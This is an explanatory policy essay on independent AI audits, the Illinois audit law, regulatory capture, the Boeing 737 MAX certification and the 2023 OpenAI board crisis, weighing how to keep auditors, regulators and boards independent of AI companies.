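
Organisations that evaluate AI models get most of their money from philanthropy and from AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. Many are small, so losing one company's contract could hurt them badly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that this dependence can make assessors less critical even if nobody commits fraud. It compares them with Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud there.

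Accounting rules elsewhere often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Few AI evaluators could meet that standard. A specialist firm whose only clients were the six companies that have agreed to hire safety auditors would get almost 17% of its fees from each if they all paid the same amount. A large accounting or consulting firm could easily stay below the limit, but it might want to sell other services to the companies it audits, as Arthur Andersen did.

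An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access to its next model. Evaluations are mostly voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could end the relationship. In the example above, continued access would count as part of the bribe. Paying evaluators from another source would not make them independent unless someone other than the company also guaranteed their access.

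Companies can also influence what the public learns. They negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator, and can affect when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish. Some don't reveal who the evaluator was. If a company commissions three assessments and publishes only the best one, the public will get a misleading picture even if every evaluator was honest.

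AI companies and evaluators have made some progress on this problem. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. A group of evaluation organisations has drafted a standard, AEF-1, that prohibits payment from depending on results and requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. Anthropic let the evaluation organisation METR read the full version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR could then say publicly whether the cuts to the published version were reasonable.

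People also move between the companies and the organisations that check them. Former OpenAI staff founded AVERI, for example, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. A former employee knows where problems are likely to be, but may have friends at the company or own shares in it. Shares are a particular problem while a company is private, because former staff often cannot sell them quickly. An auditor who hopes to work at the company later also has a reason to be lenient.

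Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, and say that lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company. But they estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, so strict rules could exclude many qualified people. Their compromise is to let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no such ties. The lead auditor must still know enough to notice when a subcontractor is too lenient toward a former employer.

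### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The law, SB 315, took its final form in July 2026 as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a certain amount of computing power. It passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, with the support of AI companies, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026).

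Each of these developers must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's main safety duties, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. One of those duties is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer writes the framework, so the auditor will partly be checking the company against its own rules. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Cooley nevertheless considers the change important because companies will have to demonstrate that their processes work instead of only describing them.

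The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. The law does not define "independent", but neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The auditor must also be competent, and its report must include the names of the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature.

These rules prohibit a bonus for a clean report, but they do not stop a developer from replacing an auditor who writes a critical one. The ban on financial interests presumably does not cover the prospect of another year's fees, since the law expressly allows the developer to pay the auditor. The law also sets no limit on how many years an auditor can serve, what share of its income can come from one client, or how soon its staff can work for that client.

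The table compares these rules with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The developer, whatever the result |
| Longest run with one client | Three years | New assignment each year | No limit |
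| Official certification | Every two years | Every two years | None |
| Independent back-checks | None | 20% of readings | None |
| Consequence for a false report | Loss of certification, on paper | Lower pay in the second year, possible loss of certification | None specified for the auditor |

The Illinois rules are weaker in several respects than the system that produced false readings in Gujarat. The share of false findings about AI companies need not be as high as Gujarat's 29%, because a handful of audits of famous companies will attract far more attention than thousands of routine pollution readings, and an auditor caught lying could be sued under other laws. But an auditor's reputation suffers only if someone discovers the lie, and the Illinois law does not provide for anyone to repeat the audit.

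The law fines developers up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum first fine. Buying a basic audit for $300,000 to $600,000 probably still makes sense. But developers have little financial reason to pay for a deeper one, because the law does not say how much assurance the audit must provide.

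The bill changed during its last weeks in the legislature. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, would have started the audits in 2027 and had no rule about financial interests or payment. But it would have let state officials read the auditor's report with only the deletions that federal law required. A second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed eight days later, added the rules on independence, delayed the audits by a year and let developers also remove trade secrets and security details from the officials' copy. The final law kept all these changes.

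The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, unredacted. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and forbid copying or note-taking, which could make it hard for anyone to check the auditor's work later. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and explain what kind of information it removed and why. Nobody outside the company has to confirm that the redactions were justified. A simple improvement would be to require the auditor to state publicly whether the redactions were justified, as METR did for Anthropic.

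MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise the law will require. Lawmakers could use the same time to decide who should choose the auditors.

### The case for letting companies hire auditors

Companies have the money to pay for audits, and they create the risk. If they did not pay, taxpayers or charities would have to, and charitable funding is too unpredictable to support annual audits of an entire industry. A company can also arrange an audit without waiting for a government to set up a new body.

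Learning how a large AI company works takes time, so changing auditors every year would waste effort, and a new auditor might miss problems that a more experienced one would recognise. Duflo and colleagues accept this for complex fields such as financial auditing and suggest that assignments there could last longer than a year. A company may also be more open with an auditor it knows and trusts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims and add expertise. A company that wants to find its own mistakes has good reason to choose the best expert available.

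Auditors also have reputations to protect. If a firm became known for passing dangerous models, nobody would believe its reports, and they would be worthless to its clients. Duflo and colleagues think this incentive is stronger when there are only a few audit firms, and they found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. But they add that in the United States, even highly concentrated markets have failed to keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight. They cite research on two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

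Most of these arguments support having companies pay auditors, or keeping auditors longer, but not letting companies choose them. Someone else could pick the auditor for a three-year term from a list of qualified, security-vetted firms, and the developer could pay it a fixed fee. The developer could object to a firm that also worked for a competitor, but it would have to give a reason and could not reject one firm after another. It could no longer choose the best expert as its auditor, but it could still hire that expert as an adviser.

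### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues think that auditors' competition for contracts from the companies they audit could turn audits into "rubber stamping", and wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. They list possible funders, including insurers, a regulator-run pool, an industry levy and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They do not recommend any of these yet because there is so little evidence, but they say that a company should not pay for its own audit when the audit is meant to detect deliberate deception.

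Insurers look promising because they lose money when an audit understates a risk. There is a precedent in Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association was the beginning of TÜV, now a large system of independent safety inspection. But insurers only care about the losses they have to cover. Some are already trying to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and no policy would cover the full cost of the worst disasters feared from AI.

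Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay the assessors. The leading AI companies would each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, even the smallest contribution should cover a year of the most thorough auditing at one company. The fund would also rotate assessors and give them a protected way to report interference.

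Under this plan, no assessor would depend on a single company, though the fund would still need money from the companies as a group. If contributions were voluntary, companies that disliked the fund's choices could jointly stop paying, so a compulsory levy would be safer. The Gujarat experiment did not test either arrangement, because the researchers raised the money for its central pool themselves.

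Public bodies can also do some of the testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, has started a programme to evaluate models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Such tests can measure a model's behaviour without relying on an auditor paid by the company, but they cannot show whether the company follows its own safety procedures.

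### An auditor of auditors

Auditors' work needs to be checked no matter who pays them. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies and sets their standards. The reform did not change who hires the auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator had supported requiring companies to rotate auditors, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

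Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and fine them or revoke their accreditation. A government would give final approval to its standards, but the body would be a non-profit, so it could pay more than a government agency and compete with AI companies for staff. It might also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, the equivalent of a back-check.

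Repeating 20% of basic audits would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 per audit. With only six companies to audit, that is about one repeat a year, and an auditor might reasonably expect to get away with a false report for several years. The body could afford to check far more often. Accreditation has limited value to a small firm, which would limit the penalty for losing it. In the earlier example, a penalty capped at 100 required a back-check rate of 60%. For six companies, that is three or four repeats a year, at an average extra cost of $180,000 to $360,000 per audit.

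A repeat audit is harder to interpret than a second pollution reading. The model may have changed in the meantime, so the company would have to preserve the version the first auditor examined. Two honest auditors can also disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, so repeated tests and checks of records would give firmer evidence of dishonesty than differences in their overall judgements.

The new body could itself come under the influence of AI companies, auditors or a government. Brundage and colleagues propose giving it several sources of funding, rules on conflicts of interest and a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments would have the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could control the body.

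## Regulators who come to serve the industry

An independent body that checks AI auditors would still work under rules written by a legislature or a government agency. If those rule-makers come to serve the AI companies, the auditors and the body that checks them can do honest work and still fail to protect the public. Researchers have studied this problem, known as regulatory capture, for decades in railways, banking, aviation and other industries. They disagree about how capture happens, how common it is and what evidence would prove it.

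### Why a regulator might side with the industry

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. One of his examples was the US quota on imported oil, which cost the country $5 billion or more a year. That was roughly $25 for each of the 200 million or so Americans at the time, too little for most people to investigate the quota, let alone campaign against it. Stigler suggested that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry as the quota. Shared among 100 companies, that would be $25 million each, enough to pay for a lot of lobbying. An organised industry can also offer politicians the votes and money they need.

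The oil companies preferred a quota to cash because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. Stigler therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to keep new competitors out. He pointed out that the US airline regulator had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

His statistical tests gave his theory only modest support. In the early 1930s, US states allowed heavier trucks where more farmers used them, where roads were better, and where rail journeys were long enough that trucks posed little threat to the railways. These three factors explained half the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. When he studied how early states licensed 11 occupations, 13 of his 22 estimates were statistically insignificant. A later critique on ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication,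 calls the phrase "as a rule" an overstatement.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) focuses on what the regulator knows. It builds on Tirole's earlier model of collusion, with an agency as the supervisor and Congress as the principal. Suppose a government will pay for a safety test that costs an AI developer either $10 million or $50 million, and only the agency can find out which. If the agency learns that the test costs $10 million but doesn't report it, the developer receives $50 million and makes a $40 million profit.

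The government could offer only $30 million unless the agency proves what the test costs. That would halve what a developer gains from the agency's silence, but a developer whose test really costs $50 million might refuse to run it. Laffont and Tirole predict that an industry has the most power over an agency when the industry wants information hidden, and less when it would benefit from disclosure.

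Neither theory covers regulators who sincerely believe that whatever suits the industry also suits the public. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture" and used the idea in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* to explain financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. According to a summary on ProMarket, he thinks regulators are more easily persuaded by people who they feel belong to their own group, who have higher status or whom they know socially. An official with no shares in the industry and no plans to work there could still be captured in this way.

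This kind of capture is hard to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that regulatory decisions have many causes and that data on regulators' social ties are scarce. Capture is also hard to distinguish from ideology, since an official may have opposed strict rules before meeting a lobbyist.

### What it takes to prove capture

People often infer capture from the fact that a company benefited from a decision. Almost every regulation benefits somebody, so this test would find capture nearly everywhere. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. Anyone who alleges capture should:

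1. give an account of the public interest that others could challenge and show to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a substantial part of the change.

In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, predicting that it would take the railways' view more as it got older. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence that the commission was captured, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected to happen.

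Historical research has also weakened some classic cases of capture. In 1927, the US radio regulator refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers blamed the influence of existing stations that wanted to keep rivals out. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that there is essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, including listeners, supported the decision.

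Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter treat it as a cost, C, to subtract from what a regulation would otherwise achieve:

net benefit = B − K − C

Suppose a regulation has a public benefit of 100 and an ordinary cost of 60. If capture adds a cost of 25, the public still gains 15. This is called weak capture, and the sensible response is to reduce the industry's influence. If capture adds a cost of 50 instead, the public loses 10 and would be better off without the regulation. This is called strong capture. It is suspected to be rare, but it may justify abolishing the regulation or replacing the agency.

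Requiring proof of intent can miss real cases of capture, because companies seldom write down that they mean to harm the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some, but they think false accusations are currently the bigger problem. Their standard is a good one for deciding whether to accuse an agency, but people who design safeguards can't wait for that much proof, because safeguards need to be in place before the harm occurs.

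### How Boeing employees came to check Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of its checking because it has too few engineers to examine every part of every aircraft. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people and prompted several investigations into how the FAA had approved the aircraft. The most detailed accounts come from a September 2020 report by the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee and from the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation.

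The FAA had first given up some control over who did the checking. It used to appoint individual company engineers, who reported to it directly. Under a system it introduced in 2005, an approved company could choose and manage the employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and the FAA office overseeing them had fewer than 50 staff. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. During the MAX project, the FAA also gave Boeing responsibility for most of the plans for showing that the aircraft met safety rules.

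Boeing shaped what the FAA knew about MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upwards. In 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA agreed.

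Boeing then underestimated the danger of MCAS. It assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". FAA standards do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out MCAS's design, which relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

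In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail as much as 2.5 degrees per activation, up from 0.6. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the changes, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements did not. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor made the software push the nose down repeatedly.

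At each step, Boeing's employees knew more than the people who were supposed to check the company's work. An honest FAA engineer could approve the documents and still miss the danger, because Boeing had decided what to write about it.

### Captured or short of capacity?

The House committee's report contains evidence of capture. It describes FAA managers overruling their own technical experts after Boeing objected, for example about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. Manufacturers had also lobbied for more delegation, and Congress expanded it in a law passed weeks before the first crash. Boeing had a financial motive to avoid extra training because it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

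Other evidence points to a lack of capacity. A panel of international aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked and had too few experienced engineers in the office overseeing Boeing. An expert committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and should continue. In 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which they would have had less need to do if the agency had already been on Boeing's side.

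Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty that helps explain why an honest regulator can be mistaken for a captured one. In a highly complex industry, even a regulator devoted to the public interest needs information from the companies, so its decisions may seem to favour them. The approval of MCAS fits this explanation better than capture, because Boeing actively kept the FAA ignorant. The overruling of experts and the growth of delegation look more like capture, though FAA managers may have sincerely believed that Boeing's engineers knew best, as Kwak's theory would predict.

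The two problems have different remedies. Hiring more engineers would not have helped if managers kept overruling them, and managers with more independence still could not have questioned a system they had hardly heard of. Either problem can also lead to the other. An agency that delegates its technical work has less reason to hire experts, and then depends more on the company. In December 2020, Congress addressed part of this by giving the FAA approval over which company employees could act on its behalf and by introducing penalties for supervisors who interfered with their work.

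### What researchers have found about AI policy

Research on AI has recorded attempts at influence much better than it has measured their effects. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, academia and civil society, mostly in the United States, and the researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

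Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and information management in nine. The status of industry figures and influence over the media each came up in seven.

Agenda-setting means steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Interviewees said companies did this by claiming that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or by moving the discussion into technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Information management includes withholding facts, and one expert noted that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. The agency in Laffont and Tirole's model has the information it hides from Congress, but an AI regulator may never receive the information it needs.

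Most of the interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. They also disagreed about what the public interest is. Between them they named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. This disagreement makes even the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard hard to meet.

The sample was small and not random, and showing interviewees a list of mechanisms may have prompted some of their answers. The counts show how many interviews included a type of influence, but they don't measure how strong that influence was. A rarely mentioned type, such as a private job offer, could affect a particular decision more than months of agenda-setting.

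Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances. They took 25 articles from a collection shared among researchers and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The most common argument against regulation was that it stifles innovation (16% of articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15%).

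The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two people labelled each article independently, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35. They settled their differences through discussion, so another team might have reached quite a different total.

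Some of the 27 mechanisms would also fail Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. For example, a government that repeats an industry argument may simply agree with it, and a company can break an existing law without influencing the regulator.

Neither study can show that industry influence changed a law, because neither establishes what the law would have contained without it. Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not establish cause. Researchers could get stronger evidence by following a bill through its drafts and comparing the clauses that companies asked lawmakers to change with similar clauses that nobody lobbied about. Even then, companies might have chosen clauses that lawmakers were already unsure about.

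The EU blamed the postponement of its human oversight rules partly on late technical standards, and it is hard to tell whether industry influence also played a part. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the European Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing down the bodies that write AI standards. If so, the industry helped cause the delay that the EU used to justify the postponement, but one interviewee's suspicion is weak evidence.

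### Rules that are too loose and rules that shut out rivals

Stigler worried about companies that use regulation against competitors. Moss and Carpenter think companies now more often try to weaken regulation, a practice they call corrosive capture. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed about AI mostly shared this second worry. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one dismissed the idea, saying that billion-dollar training runs already keep most rivals out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that companies could influence a central AI regulator, but notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers.

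There are still reasons to take Stigler's worry seriously. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), large technology companies often promote standards that mirror their own practices, knowing that rivals with fewer resources will struggle to comply. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed made a similar point. Some rules both protect the public and shut out rivals. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts that the US banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer but imposed costs that drove many smaller banks out of business.

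A thorough AI audit would also be much harder for a small developer to afford than for a large one. Lawmakers can exempt small developers to avoid this, but companies can then try to widen each exemption. A measure meant to stop rules from favoring large companies can therefore make another kind of capture easier, in which companies weaken the rules that apply to them.

A leaked bill from Anthropic shows how people can read the same proposal differently. In October 2026, Politico published the confidential draft, which Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was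 an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Critics can see this as an attempt to loosen regulation, especially since Carpenter and Moss describe how US officials have used national rules to cancel stricter state ones. Others could suspect the opposite, that a company known for its safety work would gain from a national law that made its rivals do the same. The reported details fit the second reading less well because they mostly limit what the government could do. Anthropic may also simply believe that one national law would work better than many state laws. In any case, Congress has not passed the draft, so it has not changed policy and does not meet the standard for capture.

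Companies and investors also spend money on the politicians who will vote on such bills. Birhane and colleagues report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman were among the backers of a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Wei and colleagues cite an analysis that found 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023 were hired by industry, and mention a trade association's $25 million advertising campaign about the benefits of AI.

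These sums show that the industry cares about the outcome and can outspend most opponents, but not that it bought any particular decision. Companies may spend most when they expect to lose, so high spending could accompany strict laws.

### How a weak rule disables honest reviewers

A company that influences a law has less need to corrupt the people who apply it. Carpenter and Moss note that once lawmakers have tilted a law towards an industry, it is very hard for anyone else to steer the agency applying it back towards the public interest. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to tilt the EU AI Act through a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing-power threshold for the strictest rules.

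Suppose a law requires audits of every model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and a country has four models, trained with 0.5, 2, 6 and 30 times that number. The law covers three of them. If lawmakers raise the threshold to 10²⁶, it covers only one. The two models it no longer covers are as dangerous as before, but no auditor examines them and the regulator may have no right to ask for their test results. An employee who wants to delay one of them can no longer point to a legal duty.

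A narrow definition can have the same effect. Lawmakers might require human oversight only for AI systems that "make" decisions about people. A university that uses an AI tool to rank applicants could then say that its staff make the decisions and the tool only advises. The university would no longer have to give its admissions reviewers training, time or the authority to override the tool. Even reviewers who are as honest and skilled as before could then lose the knowledge and power they need to oversee it effectively.

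Even an honest audit can produce a favorable report if the threshold is weak. In the earlier hiring example, women got interviews at 75% of the men's rate, which failed the provider's own standard of 80%. If a regulator set the legal minimum at 70%, an auditor who measured everything correctly would have to report that the tool complied. Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS had a similar effect, because everyone who accepted it then applied the weaker design requirements that came with it.

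Most safeguards against dishonest overseers would not detect a regulator who favors the industry by setting lenient rules. The back-checks in Gujarat compared one pollution reading with another, so they could reveal a false reading but not a limit that was too generous. If the state had doubled the limit, some plants would have come into compliance without emitting any less.

Auditors can reduce the damage by publishing their measurements as well as whether the system passed. A report that gives the measured figure, such as 75%, lets a journalist, a court or another country's regulator apply a stricter threshold. Auditors should also list the systems and risks that the law excluded from the audit. Neither measure helps with a model that nobody has to audit, so somebody outside the agency also needs the power to challenge the rule.

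### Safeguards for agencies

**Cooling-off periods** temporarily bar former officials from joining the companies they regulated. They reduce the value of a future job as a reward for leniency, but usually not by much. If an official expects to earn an extra $200,000 a year in industry for ten years, a two-year ban removes only a fifth of the gain. A longer ban would deter more corruption but also more recruits, which is a serious problem in a field with few experts. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much the movement of staff between government and industry mattered in 2024, but several expected it to grow once AI rules were in force. One said that government ethics offices were less rigorous about AI jobs because they did not understand the variety of roles.

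Cooling-off periods don't change the views of officials who already admire the industry. Kwak suggests recruiting regulators from more varied backgrounds and appointing an internal "devil's advocate" to argue against the prevailing view. Many of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed thought targeted measures could do little about cultural capture.

**In-house expertise** makes an agency less dependent on what companies tell it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, cited by Moss and Carpenter, found that three US public health agencies with strong scientific staff were more independent of industry than the agency that regulates gun dealers. The comparison covers only a few agencies, which differ in many other ways, but the FAA's ignorance about MCAS also suggests that in-house expertise matters. It also matters who pays the experts. Companies have funded technical staff in the US Congress, and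 a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical expertise there sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That might be because the experts know which rules would fail, or because companies fund some of them.

**Disclosure of contacts** means publishing which companies met which officials, and ideally what they asked for. Most of Wei and colleagues' experts doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. One had attended dinners that stretched the limits on gifts "to their broadest definition". Disclosure is still worth having because it would supply evidence for the third part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. A company's written request that appears almost word for word in the final rule is much better evidence than a list of donations.

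**Funded public advocates** address Stigler's problem most directly. If no one finds it worth fighting an oil quota over $25, the government can pay a small office to fight it for everyone. Moss and Carpenter report research by Daniel Schwarcz suggesting that such advocates work best when they have a clear, shared purpose and combine expertise with public legitimacy. An advocate for "the public" on AI might struggle to find such a purpose, given how many different goals the experts named. An office only for people denied jobs or benefits by AI systems would have a clearer task. Its budget should not depend on the agency it challenges.

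Overlapping agencies make secret deals harder, because a company has to win over several regulators instead of one. Laffont and David Martimort showed in a theoretical model that dividing information between regulators can hinder collusion. But McCarty's work suggests that dividing scarce experts between agencies may leave no agency able to understand the industry. Companies may also be able to choose the most lenient regulator, as some US banks have done.

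Agencies also need to check for themselves. Before the crashes, aviation authorities in other countries had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the MAX, so their own approvals added little protection. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did. Having several regulators helped once they were willing to reach their own conclusions.

**Courts** can cancel a rule that lacks adequate evidence or reasoning. Moss and Carpenter report Elizabeth Magill's argument that judges are usually harder to capture than regulators, partly because US federal judges serve for life. But a court normally acts only after an agency has made a decision and someone with the legal right to sue has done so. Courts therefore work poorly against corrosive capture, where the agency may have done nothing. For this reason, Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz want the White House office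 that reviews US regulations to also examine agencies' failures to act.

AI companies can also go to court, and they can usually afford better lawyers than their critics. A judge can make an agency follow the law but cannot easily fix a law that is too narrow. That takes new legislation, which the public often starts to demand only after a disaster. In the United States, even the enforcement of existing mine safety rules became stricter after highly publicised accidents, according to research by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer that Moss and Carpenter describe.

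## Boards, trusts and whistleblowers as checks on a company's leaders

A regulator mostly learns what a company's leaders choose to tell it, unless somebody inside the company corrects them. But most people who could correct them also report to them. A head of safety who thinks a model is dangerous can tell the chief executive, who can release it anyway. When the leaders themselves are deceiving people, the remaining checks are directors or trustees with legal authority over them, and employees willing to report them to the board or to someone outside the company.

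### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board had about as much formal power over a chief executive as any board can have. A non-profit controlled the company, so the directors did not answer to shareholders. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

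The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no examples. A fuller account emerged in May 2026, when several of those involved testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo for the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

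OpenAI's directors had the authority to act but very little information of their own. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported Toner's testimony that she learned about ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. In a 2024 podcast, she also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

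The evidence against Altman therefore had to come from people who worked for him. Sutskever spent about a year gathering it and discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In an October 2025 deposition, he said that Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in his 52-page document and that the board's process had been rushed. The directors could not easily check the document's claims, because if they had questioned other staff, Altman might have found out before they had decided what to do.

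OpenAI's directors had little information and even less support when they dismissed Altman. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many expected to sell shares soon in a deal valuing the company at $86 billion, so they had a financial reason to want Altman back, in addition to any loyalty they felt. The board gave them no evidence to weigh against either motive. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

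Sutskever and Murati signed the employees' letter. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to prevent the company's destruction. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and two new directors joined D'Angelo. The old board had the legal power to replace one executive, but the company was worth little without the 700 employees, whom the board could not replace.

### Altman's defence and the later reviews

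Altman told the court that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and called himself an honest and trustworthy businessman, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He spoke of misunderstandings, said he had not known about some of the specific accusations, and criticised how the board removed him.

Some of the evidence supports Altman. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board.

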